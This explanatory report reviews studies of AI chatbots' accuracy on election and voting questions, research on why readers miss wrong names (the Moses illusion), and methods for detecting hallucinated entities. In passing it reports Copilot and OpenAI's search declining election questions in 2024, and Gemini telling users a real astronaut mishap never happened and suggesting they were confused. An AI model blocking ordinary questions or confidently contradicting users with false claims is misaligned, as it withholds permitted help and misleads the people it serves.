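About ten of the 16 points lost in Spanish came from omissions, and the other six from outdated or false statements. A typical Spanish answer had the main fact right but left out an exception or a deadline. Some literal translations also confused the polling place with the county's election office.

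Some answers gave outdated rules, an error similar to naming a former chancellor as the current one. Minnesota used to require that the witness for an absentee ballot be a notary or a registered voter in the state. Since 2024 any adult US citizen has qualified, but the models often gave the old rule. Five of the six models told Arizona voters that they had five business days after the election to fix a signature problem, when the limit for 2026 was five calendar days. Because business days exclude weekends, a voter who trusted that answer could miss the deadline. DeepSeek made this kind of error most often, giving outdated information in 20% of its English answers.

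The effect of a question's wording on the answers is clearest in Utah, where voters have to write four digits of an identification number on a mail ballot. A ballot without them can still count, because officials can check the signature instead. When the question was about the digits, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. Of 36 answers to more general questions about voting by mail, nine mentioned the digits and only four mentioned the signature check.

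De la Fuente and colleagues conclude that 12% of English answers, the outdated and inaccurate ones, could seriously mislead a voter. But their coding rules define an incomplete answer as one whose core is correct but which could lead to a rejected ballot, a missed deadline or a voter being turned away. Under that definition, the 16% of answers that were incomplete should also count, which raises the total to nearly 30%. Elsewhere, though, they describe incomplete answers as missing information that "would be useful to a voter", and many of the omissions may have been that minor.

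The models did well on the questions with disputed claims. They rejected the claim in 91% of English answers and 89% of Spanish ones, and endorsed it in 4 of 300 English answers and 7 of 300 Spanish ones. In the test by Suzgun and colleagues, some chatbots accepted false premises far more often, but those premises were made by slightly changing that week's news. Journalists have been rebutting stories about hacked voting machines for years, so a search finds the rebuttal. A search is much less likely to find an article saying that a particular person is not running for county treasurer.

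The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good also tested seven chatbots on voting logistics. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) reports that 13.9% of the answers in October were wrong or outdated, and that 5.9% could have misled a voter. Apparently the nonprofit thought more than half of the faulty answers would do no practical harm, whereas de la Fuente and colleagues assumed that all the faulty answers they found might do harm. The two overall error rates are close, but the 5.9% and the 12% reflect different judgments about harm.

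Claude gave wrong or outdated answers about a third of the time, Copilot about a quarter and ChatGPT about a tenth. Anthropic objected that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it had got similar results on the web version. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's election answers.

### Candidate lists and answers about election news

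*AI and Elections* (2026), by States United, a nonprofit that works on election administration, reports a much lower error rate. States United asked ChatGPT and Google's AI search common voter questions in two rounds. In September and October 2025, 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's contained verifiable factual errors. In January and February 2026, none of the 402 responses did.

Part of that zero comes from a change at Google, which on about 2 February began replacing its written answers to election questions with plain lists of links. Such lists contain almost nothing that could be false. They made up all 79 responses collected through one of the test accounts and many of the other Google responses. The second round also covered only three states, compared with six in the first. But neither point explains ChatGPT's result, since it kept writing full answers, and its improvement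 seems real for the questions asked.

States United did not count a missing candidate as an error. ChatGPT left out at least one declared candidate in 88.9% of its answers about who was running for governor, and Google did so in 44.4% of its written answers. These percentages come from very few answers, probably 16 of 18 for ChatGPT and 4 of 9 for Google. Arizona had at least nine candidates for governor at the time, and every written answer about that race was incomplete. All the people named were real candidates, so a reader could not have told from the answers that others were missing.

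States United seems too pessimistic in calling this a structural limitation on the grounds that candidate lists change faster than AI systems retrieve information. State election offices publish lists of the people who have filed, and an assistant that checked the list when someone asked would be nearly up to date. In the test, the assistants relied heavily on Wikipedia for candidates and almost never linked to a state election site. They can evidently direct people to state sites, because ChatGPT did so in 88.2% of its answers to voters asking for their nearest polling place.

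For *Introducing NewsBench*, Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, gave ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok 3,136 prompts about news in general and used AI judges to assess the answers. About 30% of all answers contained at least one factual error. For questions about elections, the figure was nearly 36%, according to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), a syndicated version of the Bloomberg report, puts Grok's rate on those questions at nearly 52%.

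Forum AI's more widely quoted figure, that 90% of election answers were flawed, also counts answers with a partisan slant or an unsuitable source, such as a foreign state-controlled news outlet. If 36% of answers had a factual error, at least 54% failed only on bias or sources. The 36% is the share of answers that contained an error, not the share of claims that were wrong.

The judges matched the consensus of human experts 86% of the time. If they had wrongly flagged 14% of sound answers as inaccurate, no chatbot could have had an error rate much below 14%, but ChatGPT's was about 9% across all topics. Most of the disagreements must therefore have had other causes, such as missed errors or differences over bias.

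In one of Forum AI's examples, Claude attributed two quotations about campaign strategy to Representative Raúl Grijalva of Arizona, who had died months earlier. NPR had attributed them to Adelita Grijalva, his daughter and successor in Congress. Because the two share a surname and a party and have held the same seat, only someone who knew about the succession would be likely to notice the error.

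The British think tank Demos tested five chatbot services before the Scottish Parliament election of May 2026. Robinson reports that Demos asked each service 75 questions about three real constituencies on 27 March, and that 34.1% of the answers contained factual errors. According to Local Government Lawyer, the errors included a wrong election date, an invented candidate and two invented scandals, one over expenses and one over nepotism. The 34.1% figure is an average across services as different as ChatGPT and Replika, a companion chatbot that few people would use to look up election facts, so it doesn't describe any one product.

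### The tests compared

The table covers only the main result of each test. The figures for de la Fuente and colleagues are for ordinary questions in English.

| Test | Date | Systems | Questions | Unit counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schaul and Duncan, *Washington Post* | Published October 2026 | Six chatbots | Voter guides for addresses in every US county | Guides, then guides that named a district | 48% named no district; 22% of the rest named a wrong one |
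| De la Fuente and colleagues | June 2026 | Six models | Voting rules in ten states | Answers | 6% outdated, 6% inaccurate, 16% incomplete |
| Innovating for the Public Good | October 2026 | Seven chatbots | Voting logistics | Answers | 13.9% wrong or outdated; 5.9% could mislead a voter |
| Forum AI | Published May 2026 | Four chatbots | Election news and politics | Answers with at least one factual error | Nearly 36% |
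| States United | Autumn 2025, then early 2026 | ChatGPT and Google AI | Voting rules, dates and candidates | Answers with a verifiable error | 8.2% and 6.9%, then 0% |
| Demos | 27 March 2026 | Five services | Three Scottish constituencies | Answers with factual errors | 34.1% |

No figure in the table measures how often chatbots name the wrong candidate or officeholder. Only the *Post*'s 22% measures how often they confuse one electoral district with another. States United measured missing candidates, not wrong ones. Demos combined candidates with dates, identification rules and other topics. The tests by de la Fuente and colleagues and by Innovating for the Public Good concern voting procedures, and none of the ordinary questions in de la Fuente and colleagues' test asks who holds an office or is running for one. Forum AI's rate covers any factual error in an answer about election news.

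Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* describes a 2024 test in which a majority of human raters judged about half of five models' answers about voting inaccurate. One answer, from Meta's Llama 2, was that Californians could vote by text message. The newer figures for voting rules are lower, between 0% and 14%, but the questions and the standard of accuracy were different, so the drop is only a rough indication that newer assistants do better.

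### How test conditions affect the rates

Error rates can be much higher when the questions are difficult. States United asked about basics such as registration and the date of the primary in early 2026, and found no errors in answers about Arizona, Michigan and Pennsylvania. De la Fuente and colleagues tested the same three states a few months later, and 16% of the answers about Pennsylvania were outdated or inaccurate. On one Pennsylvania question, all six models said in at least one language that officials could reject a mail ballot just because its envelope had a missing or incorrect date. That answer was outdated because a court had ruled against the practice in 2025.

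De la Fuente and colleagues also chose states with new rules, pending lawsuits or a history of disputes, and they warn against reading their results as a national average. Even among these states, the share of outdated or inaccurate answers ranged from 7% in Georgia to 28% in Ohio. In Arizona, no model got more than 70% of its answers fully right, which suggests that current information was hard to find. Scores varied much more between models in Ohio, from 30% to 83%.

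Five of the six models in that study answered through a developer interface, which lets software send questions to a model directly. In the consumer app, the company adds standing instructions, filters and election notices, so Anthropic's objection to the other test is reasonable in principle. But it's unclear whether the app would be more accurate, because a free app may sometimes answer without searching, and these researchers had search enabled. The best evidence is the nonprofit's finding that Claude did about as badly on the web, but the nonprofit is a party to the dispute.

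Testers also usually start with a blank account, while a real user may have months of earlier conversations that influence the reply. Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* describes a project to study this variation by researchers including Adam Berinsky and Charles Stewart III. The researchers considered it too early for firm conclusions about accuracy or bias.

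Because models choose words partly at random, asking each question once gives an unreliable result for that question. An average over many questions is more reliable because lucky and unlucky answers tend to cancel out. In the ten-state study, each model gave 150 ordinary answers in English, so a score near 64% has a standard error of about four percentage points. The lead of GPT-5.5 and Gemini is too large to be sampling error. The order of the other four, which scored between 61% and 66%, could easily change if someone repeated the test.

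ChatGPT also had the lowest error rate of the four chatbots in Forum AI's test, and it did far better than Claude or Copilot in Innovating for the Public Good's test. Claude did poorly in all three studies. Since the researchers used different questions and graders, this agreement is better evidence than any single ranking. The agreement doesn't extend to districts and candidates, however, and ChatGPT produced some of the *Post*'s worst examples.

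### Partnerships with election-data providers

In 2024, Microsoft's Copilot and OpenAI's new search service avoided wrong election answers by declining election questions and referring users elsewhere, according to *Voter's Helper*. For 2026, developers instead arranged for outside organizations to supply or link to election information.

The main supplier is Democracy Works, a nonprofit whose staff collect voting information from election offices. Its *Powering the Election Information Infrastructure AI Depends On* explains that every jurisdiction publishes this information differently, while AI tools need it in one standard form. The organization checks the information and provides it through an interface that other companies' software can query. An assistant with this data can look up a deadline in a maintained record instead of extracting it from whatever page a search returns.

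OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) promised information from Democracy Works on registration, voting procedures and polling places, starting in the autumn. It also announced live vote counts from the Associated Press for the United States and Brazil. Anthropic also uses Democracy Works, and Tech Policy Press reports that Anthropic's arrangement includes banners. A banner can send a voter to a reliable source, but it doesn't correct a wrong name in the answer beneath it. A test through the developer interface also wouldn't normally record whether the banner appeared.

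Most of the published tests can't show whether OpenAI's arrangement works, because they took place before it began. De la Fuente and colleagues caution that their June results may not fully reflect either company's partnership. In October results from Innovating for the Public Good, ChatGPT was still wrong or outdated about one time in ten, and the *Post* also published ChatGPT errors that month. But neither result shows whether the partner's data was available for those questions. Measuring the effect would require asking the same questions with and without the data.

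OpenAI mainly promised help with how and where to vote, so some of the errors in the *Post*'s guides also fall outside that promise. A chatbot could use that information perfectly and still list a Senate race that doesn't exist. The underlying data also covers ballot information and elections from the federal level down to school boards, according to a listing in the Civic Tech Field Guide, a directory of civic technology projects, but only for jurisdictions of more than 5,000 people. Most American towns are smaller than that, so for a village council race an assistant still has to rely on the open web, where the best match may be another AI-generated page.

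## Why readers overlook a wrong name

Suppose an assistant writes in late 2026 that "Chancellor Scholz defended the new budget in the Bundestag on Tuesday". A reader who knows Merz is chancellor could catch the error. Other readers might catch it from something odd in the sentence, a contradiction elsewhere in the answer, a hedge such as "as far as I know", or a link to a page that names Merz.

A substituted name removes most of these cues. The sentence seems plausible because Scholz is a real politician who did defend budgets in the Bundestag. Nothing nearby contradicts it unless the model also gives a conflicting fact, as Copilot did when it named Francis as the current pope and then gave the date of his death. The model may state the name without hedging, and a link helps only readers who open it. Readers are left with their own knowledge, and psychologists have known since 1981 that people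 often fail to use it.

### The Moses illusion

When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, most people answer "two", even if they know that the biblical ark was Noah's. The psychologists Erickson and Mattson first demonstrated this "Moses illusion" in 1981. They warned people that some questions might be faulty and impossible to answer, then showed them each question on a screen for five seconds. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) reports that participants answered the four faulty questions as if nothing were wrong 52.3% of the time, although they knew the correct names. An article in The Conversation puts the share who missed the error at 80%, which may refer to the Moses question alone.

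In a second experiment, participants judged statements such as "Moses took two animals of each kind on the Ark" as true or false, and the rate fell to 26.5%. Participants now only had to check the sentence, but the wrong name had also moved to the front, so either change could have contributed to the drop.

Speckmann and Unkelbach tested two simple explanations, politeness and laziness, in four experiments with 914 people. Participants might notice the mistake and answer anyway to be cooperative, so the researchers included a "can't be answered" option with every question. In one experiment, 200 Americans still gave the ordinary answer to 53% of the faulty questions. The researchers then asked for each correct name directly. Excluding questions for which a participant did not know the correct name lowered the rate by only about two percentage points. To test for laziness, they paid some students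 30 cents for each right answer and took away 30 cents for each wrong one. These students gave the ordinary answer to 40% of the faulty questions, while students with no money at stake did so for 48%.

Kamas, Reder and Ayers (1996), in *Partial matching in the Moses illusion*, explain the effect by how people search their memory. Readers loosely compare a sentence with what they remember and accept it if enough of it fits. Moses is a biblical figure, so he fits well enough in a question about the ark, but Richard Nixon does not.

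Earlier experiments had weakened two rival explanations, one that readers skip the wrong name and the other that they find the correct fact too hard to recall. When readers missed a wrong name, they had spent at least as long on it as when they caught it. People who studied the relevant facts beforehand answered faster and knew more of the answers, but they were no better at spotting wrong names. Someone who read about Chancellor Merz in the morning could therefore still miss "Chancellor Scholz" in the afternoon.

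(Kim and colleagues borrow the idea for language models, using "semantic illusion" for a wrong answer that some rewording of the question corrects.)

### How similar names hide the error

*Moses and the Ark* (Büttner, 2002) tabulates two decades of these experiments. People usually miss a wrong name more often when it is more closely related to the right one. In *Moses illusions, fast and slow*, Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025) gave 200 Americans questions with either a close substitute, such as Moses for Noah, or a more distant one, such as Goliath. The table shows how often people failed to reject the wrong word.

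| Experiment | Close substitute | More distant substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Van Oostendorp and de Mul, 1990, true-or-false statements | 29% | 16% |
| Hannon and Daneman, 2001, questions | 44–47% | 32–36% |
| Beucler and colleagues, unlimited time | 70% | 53% |
| Beucler and colleagues, five seconds and a memory task | 87% | 71% |

The 1990 figures count only people who accepted the false statement, while the later figures count every failure to reject the question, including "don't know" answers. The percentages can therefore be compared only within a row.

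A few of the questions that Beucler and colleagues used are about politics. One asks what kind of tree "the later president Lincoln" allegedly chopped down, a story told about George Washington, and a version with a more distant name uses Nixon instead. Another asks which country Margaret Thatcher was president of. The rates cover all 20 questions, most of which have nothing to do with politics, but Nixon is a much less absurd substitute in a question about presidents than in one about the ark. A former chancellor named as the current one is an even closer match for the correct person, because both have held the same office in the same country.

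Shared surnames make detection even harder. In 2000 the psychologists Shafto and MacKay asked people what famous line Louis Armstrong said when he first set foot on the moon, substituting the jazz musician for Neil Armstrong. Participants caught 91% of unrelated names, 70% of names close in meaning, and only 51% of names that resembled the right one in both meaning and sound. Claude's confusion of Raúl Grijalva with his daughter Adelita falls into that last group.

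Whether readers notice a wrong word also depends on the rest of the sentence. Barton and Sanford (1993) asked people where to bury the survivors of an accident. Depending on the wording, 73–93% noticed that survivors aren't buried when the accident was a bicycle crash, but only 26–46% did when it was a plane crash, where both survivors and burials are familiar topics. Similarly, the name of any recent German chancellor fits in a news story about the budget.

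Readers are also more likely to miss an error when the sentence emphasizes something else. In a French experiment from 1988, people accepted the wrong name 9% of the time when the sentence began "It was Moses who...", and 34% of the time when the same construction emphasized another word. Baker and Wagner (1987) had people underline false information in short paragraphs. In complex sentences, readers found 80% of the errors in main clauses and 69% in subordinate clauses.

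Readers should therefore be relatively likely to notice a wrong name when it directly answers the question "Who is the chancellor?" But people who ask that question usually don't know the answer, so they have nothing to compare the name with. The Moses illusion affects people who do know, and is a bigger danger when the name appears in passing, as when an answer about German pensions mentions "Scholz's government".

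Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh (2010), in *Memory and the Moses illusion*, found that many participants overlooked wrong names and that this harmed their memory. According to Beucler and colleagues, people who had seen the faulty questions did worse when later asked for the correct facts. A reader who misses an outdated officeholder might likewise find it harder to recall the current one, although the experiment did not test political news.

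### Experiments with machine-written text

Early studies of machine-written text mostly tested whether readers could recognize it. Kreps, McCain and Brundage (2022) found that people struggled to tell news articles written by GPT-2, a 2019 model, from human journalism. The gains in credibility shrank as the versions of GPT-2 got larger. These results are now mainly of historical interest. Recognizing a machine's style is also a different skill from noticing a false detail, so a reader may correctly guess that a program wrote an article and still believe the wrong name in it.

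Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, directly tested how well people detect false details. They had GPT-3.5 answer general-knowledge questions correctly and then write one version of each answer with a subtle fabrication and another with an obvious one. In one set of answers, "white" became "pale violet hue" in the subtle version and "a brilliant shade of neon green" in the obvious one. Each of 419 Americans rated the accuracy of 18 answers, six of each kind, on a scale from 1 to 5. About half saw a warning with every answer that it might contain inaccurate information about "people, places, or facts".

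| Type of answer | Judged correctly without a warning | Judged correctly with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Subtle fabrication | 25% | 32% |
| Obvious fabrication | 48% | 57% |

For a fabrication, only a rating of 1 or 2 counted as correct, so random clicking would have been right 40% of the time. People did worse than that on subtle fabrications because they tended to give answers the benefit of the doubt. But it would be wrong to conclude that three quarters of the subtle fabrications convinced the reader, because a rating of 3, "unsure", also counted as a failure, and those shown without a warning averaged 3.3. Accurate answers averaged 4.0.

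When asked why they had judged an answer false, 71% of the participants in Nahar and colleagues' study mentioned claims that they could not verify, 58% logical errors, and 58% a lack of common sense. "Chancellor Scholz defended the budget" contains no logical error and doesn't conflict with common sense, so two of these three signs are missing. A wrong name may therefore be harder to catch than the fabrications in the study, though the study left out political questions and did not test the names of officeholders.

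Readers also overlook wrong names because correct-looking answers inspire confidence. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Smyth and colleagues, 2025) measures the *calibration gap*, the difference between people's confidence in a model's answers and the model's internal confidence. If a model's probabilities imply a 60% chance that an answer is right and readers put the chance at 80%, the gap is 20 percentage points. The paper also measures the *discrimination gap*, the difference between how well people's confidence and the model's confidence separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

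In experiments with multiple-choice and short-answer questions, people overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the model's usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Similarly, a paragraph on Olaf Scholz's career could make his name look like a better-researched answer than the name alone, without adding any evidence that he is still chancellor.

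Both gaps narrowed when Steyvers and colleagues changed the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence. This should help readers when the model is guessing the name of an obscure mayor. It would help less when the model names a former officeholder. In tests by Elbadry and colleagues, models were often as confident of an outdated name as of a correct one, so an explanation that reflected this confidence would still mislead readers.

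### Confident tone and polished structure

The journalists in the EBU–BBC study found significant accuracy problems in a fifth of the assistants' answers and also criticized how the answers were presented. Reviewers at GPB, the Georgian public broadcaster, thought that the answers, especially those from ChatGPT and Gemini, created "a dangerous illusion of reliability" because they looked like finished news articles, with a confident tone and a summary structure. A BBC reviewer complained that the assistants never answered "we don't know" and filled the gap with explanation, where a good journalist would explain what remains uncertain.

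Formatting can lend the same false authority. Quotation marks and a heading like "Key Quotes" imply that someone has selected and checked the words. When asked why refuse collectors in Birmingham were on strike, Perplexity used both to present statements from a union leader and the city council. The union leader's words differed from those in the BBC article that Perplexity cited, and the BBC could not find the council's statement anywhere.

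Some answers even implied that the user was mistaken. Two astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, had spent nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days because their spacecraft malfunctioned. When the Finnish broadcaster Yle asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini answered that this had not happened and that the user might be thinking of a science-fiction film. The Portuguese broadcaster RTP got a very similar answer. A reader who only vaguely remembered the news could easily believe such an answer.

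These are professional reviewers' opinions about what would mislead an audience. The study did not show the answers to ordinary readers or measure what they believed. The finding that longer explanations raise confidence makes the reviewers' concern plausible, but that finding is about length, not tone or headings.

### What people say about trust and checking

Surveys differ widely on how much people trust AI. BBC research cited in the EBU study found that just over a third of UK adults, and almost half of those under 35, completely trust AI to produce accurate summaries of information. The Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) puts trust in chatbots' answers at 20% across 48 countries and territories and only 6% in the UK, the lowest of all.

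Much of the difference probably comes from the questions. One survey asked about summarizing information, which sounds like a clerical task, while the Reuters Institute asked about chatbots as a source of news. Only 4% of people in the UK use chatbots for news each week, so most British respondents were judging something they do not use. Neither survey measured how people react to a particular answer. Someone who distrusts chatbots in general may still accept a minister's name because nothing about it looks wrong.

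The EBU study also cites research in which only 24% of Americans who get news from chatbots said they find it easy to tell what is true. This suggests many users are aware of the problem. The figure does not measure how well they detect errors, and people cannot report errors they failed to notice.

The most obvious way to check a name is to open the cited page. In the Reuters Institute survey, 42% of people who use chatbots for news said they always or often click through to the original source, ranging from 26% in Denmark to 56% in South Korea. The figures were 44% for search engines and 36% for social media. The institute warns that people's behavior may differ from what they report, and the true share could be much lower.

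The most common reason chatbot users gave for clicking through to a source was to get more detail about the story rather than to verify it, although they mentioned verifying it more often than users of search engines or social media did. Chatbot users also follow the news more closely than most, with 38% in the survey's most engaged group compared with 22% of all respondents. If chatbots spread to people who follow politics less closely, the share of users who check sources or recognize a wrong name without checking could fall.

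### What helps readers notice

Cantor and Marsh (2017), in *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, found that expertise makes people less likely to miss errors that contradict facts from their own field. A political correspondent should therefore notice more often than a general reader when a text names a former minister as the current one, at least in the country the correspondent covers.

People who fall for the illusion often have some sense that something is wrong. In one experiment by Beucler and colleagues, participants under time pressure reported 71% confidence when they missed a wrong word, compared with 87% when they correctly answered a question with no error. This doubt is weak, and in another of their experiments it was weakest for the wrong words that fooled the most people. Some participants rejected the faulty question immediately, so catching an error does not always require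 long thought.

People catch more errors when they read specifically for them than when they read for information. In one experiment by Kamas and colleagues, people whose only task was to spot faulty questions caught 62% of them, while people who also had to answer the questions caught 40%. Some of the gain came from being more willing to call any question faulty. Similarly, people who first studied the correct facts with the key name in capitals missed fewer wrong names but were no better at telling faulty questions from sound ones. Asking people beforehand about a difference between the correct name and the wrong one worked better. They missed 30% of the wrong names, compared with 42% after an irrelevant question. For an editor, "When did Scholz leave office?" is probably a more useful prompt than "Check the names."

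Song and Schwarz (2008), in *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, found that people were more likely to notice the wrong name when the print was hard to read, apparently because they relied less on the first answer that came to mind. This suggests that wrong names are harder to notice in smooth, easily read answers. However, people reading the difficult print also gave fewer correct answers to a question that contained no error, so the study is not a good reason to make chatbot text less legible.

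In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, a warning lowered people's ratings of fabricated answers and left their ratings of accurate ones unchanged. Warned readers caught only about seven more of every hundred subtle fabrications, though. They still missed two thirds of them and were no less willing to share them. Other research on warnings is mixed, and some studies found that warnings also reduce trust in genuine news.

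The participants also saw the warning only 18 times, in a single session that asked them to judge accuracy. Someone who uses an assistant every day sees the same general notice beside both right and wrong names, and may soon stop reading it. A warning that appeared only beside doubtful names would give the reader a reason to check them, but it would require software that can identify those names.

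## How well software detects a wrong name

An assistant that warns users only about doubtful names needs software to identify them. Detectors draw on four kinds of evidence: the probabilities of the words in an answer, the agreement among repeated answers, the model's internal activity, and outside sources. Most detectors score each answer and flag those above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more wrong names but also flags more right ones. Researchers therefore usually compare detectors by AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer scores higher than a randomly chosen right one.

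Most tests of these methods use trivia, reading comprehension and general knowledge, so any estimate of how well the methods would detect a wrong minister's name is partly inference.

### The probability of the words

A model computes a probability for every token it writes, so obtaining this evidence takes almost no extra computation. A common score is perplexity, which the detector calculates by averaging the logarithms of the probabilities, reversing the sign and taking the exponential. If a model writes an obscure mayor's name in two tokens with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.3, the perplexity is 5.8, roughly as if the model had chosen among six equally likely tokens at each step. If it writes "Olaf Scholz" with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.99, the perplexity is 1.06, close to the minimum of 1.

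Perplexity can reveal that a model is guessing among many names, but it can't flag an outdated name that thousands of old pages have made probable. It can also cause false alarms, because a model that always names Merz may still split its probability between starting the answer with "Friedrich" and starting it with "The". Once the model has written "Olaf", "Scholz" is almost certain to follow, whether or not it is right. Most of the useful evidence is therefore in the first token of the name, and averaging over a whole paragraph can hide it.

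Some detectors also use the probabilities of tokens the model did not choose. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Tokens to Semantics*, using finance and law questions from AA-Omniscience. A typical error was giving 15 December 2021 instead of 15 December 2022. Using the three most likely tokens at each step instead of one raised the AUROC from 0.62 to 0.72.

Outsiders can't always get these numbers. For GPT-5.4, the newest commercial model in the study, the developer interface returned only one candidate for each token, so the detector could measure only how much the model's confidence varied across repeated answers to the same question. The detector's AUROC ranged from 0.56, on summaries of texts with easily confused names, to 0.81, on amounts read from handwritten cheques.

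### Agreement among repeated answers

A model that is guessing a mayor's name may give a different one each time. *Semantic entropy*, the method that Farquhar and colleagues present in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measures this variation in three steps:

1. The model answers the same question about ten times.
2. A second language model compares the answers and groups those that imply each other, so "Merz" and "The chancellor is Friedrich Merz" belong together.
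3. The software calculates how widely the answers are spread over the groups.

The formula is

**SE = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ**

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. (The full version weights each answer by its probability instead of counting it once, but the two performed about equally well.) If five of ten answers name one mayor, three name another and two name a third, the result is −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2), or 1.03.

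| Ten answers to "Who is the mayor?" | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| All ten give the same name | 0 |
| Nine give one name, one gives another | 0.33 |
| Five, three and two give three different names | 1.03 |
| Ten different names | 2.30 |

The score measures disagreement, not error. Ten answers of "Olaf Scholz" score zero, just like ten answers of "Friedrich Merz". Farquhar and colleagues state plainly that the method does not help with consistent errors learned from training data, which is how a stale name usually arises. (Elbadry and colleagues confirmed that confidence-based methods mostly miss outdated names.)

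Disagreement can also be harmless. Pawar and colleagues give the example of a question about the size of a criminal jury, which has several right answers because it depends on the jurisdiction. "Who is the sheriff of Washington County?" also has several right answers. Software can also group answers wrongly. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, it separated "1998" from "1 October 1998" and treated a correct answer as doubtful. "Friedrich Merz" and "Friedrich Merz, since May 2025" could cause the same false alarm, because only the longer answer implies the other.

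Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of tasks and models, compared with 0.69 for a version that counted different wordings of the same answer as different answers. The models were Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral, all now old. Newer results are weaker. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 detectors on 17 datasets and found AUROCs of only 0.59 to 0.66 for semantic entropy on question answering, lower than for plain perplexity. It used five answers per question instead of ten and included multiple-choice questions, which may explain part of the difference.

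Errors are especially hard to detect when names are easy to confuse. Pawar and colleagues had models summarize invented financial texts full of similar company names and figures. When a model made an error, all ten summaries fell into a single group 99% of the time, so semantic entropy was zero. On ambiguous general-knowledge questions, this happened in 39% of cases.

The 99% probably overstates how consistent the errors were. Pawar and colleagues converted each summary to a list of numbers and grouped summaries whose lists were at least 90% similar by a standard measure, instead of checking whether the summaries implied each other. Two long summaries that differ in a single name could easily be grouped together this way. In support of this, a score that kept the small differences reached an AUROC of 0.75 on GPT-5.4's summaries, while standard semantic entropy was at chance (0.49). But the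 same score did no better than chance on GPT-4.1-mini's summaries, so coarse grouping can't be the whole explanation.

Long answers need an extra stage, because a model asked twice for a politician's biography may cover different facts each time. Farquhar and colleagues had software extract each claim, write questions that the claim would answer, and ask the model each question three more times. On 150 claims from GPT-4 biographies of little-documented people, this worked better than asking the model whether each claim was true, but it multiplied the number of model calls.

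### Probes that flag names as the model writes them

Probes don't need repeated answers because they read the model's internal activity while it writes. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to score every token, so software could flag a name as soon as it appeared. They asked models for long, detailed answers on subjects such as famous people and court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet, with web search, then marked each name, date, place and citation as supported or not. Each probe learned to predict these labels from the activity in one of the model's last layers. A name's score was the highest score among its tokens.

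For Llama 3.3 70B, the simple probe had an AUROC of 0.87 on long answers, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy. A stronger version, which also made small trainable changes to the model, reached 0.90. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of supported entities, it caught 72% of unsupported ones. It did about as well on medical questions, which were not in its training data.

These figures depend on the accuracy of the labels. When Obeso and colleagues planted 904 errors in Wikipedia passages, the labelling system found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. A human checker agreed with 84% of its labels in a sample of 50.

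The method's main limitation is that Obeso and colleagues designed it for fabricated entities, so it is much better suited to catching a made-up mayor than a real person given the wrong office. They warn that many errors consist of a false relationship between real entities, such as "Chancellor Scholz" in 2026, where both the man and the office are real. The labelling system sometimes marked a whole phrase when no single name was at fault, so the probe may have learned to catch some of these errors, but the study gives no separate figure for them.

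Obeso and colleagues also tried stopping an answer and replacing it with "I don't know" whenever the probe's score became too high. On SimpleQA, this made the remaining answers more reliable, but reducing errors meaningfully also meant replacing about half of the correct answers. They consider the method too unreliable for commercial use.

The probes in Preiß (2025), *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs*, beat earlier designs on average but did not work well on types of test that were not in their training data. The probe built by Obeso and colleagues generalized better, possibly because they used about 25,000 examples from five models. Even so, probes trained only on short trivia answers scored about 0.10 lower on long text than those trained on long text, so a developer who wants to check voter guides should probably not train a probe on quiz questions.

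### Checking claims against sources

Without a source to check against, a detector is limited by what its model knows. In *HAD*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to find errors from the text alone. It distinguished texts with errors from those without 89% of the time, but did badly on wrong facts. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that are real, was 36 out of 100 for misremembered facts and 27 for errors such as confusing two people or periods. It often labelled these errors as correct, mainly because it lacked the background knowledge.

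Source-checking software splits a text into claims, searches for evidence on each one, and has a language model decide whether the evidence supports it. This can in principle catch a name that the model that wrote the text gets wrong every time. It also works on text from any model, because it doesn't need access to that model's probabilities or internal activity.

Software can miss an outdated name when an old page supports it. For example, a model might write in late 2026, "Chancellor Scholz defended the new budget in the Bundestag on Tuesday." The software might split this into "Olaf Scholz is Chancellor of Germany" and "Olaf Scholz defended the budget in the Bundestag". A search could return a 2023 government page for the first claim and a 2023 news report for the second. Both pages are accurate for their date and support the claims as worded, so the software would mark the sentence as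 correct.

Two steps in this process make the error harder to detect. Splitting the sentence removed "Tuesday", the only sign that it was about the present, and a search query containing "Chancellor Scholz" tends to return pages from his time in office. A better checker would add the date to each claim, compare it with the dates of the pages, and search for the current officeholder rather than for evidence supporting the name. These changes would not help if the newest page were wrong, as with the AI-generated site that put Burke County in the wrong congressional district.

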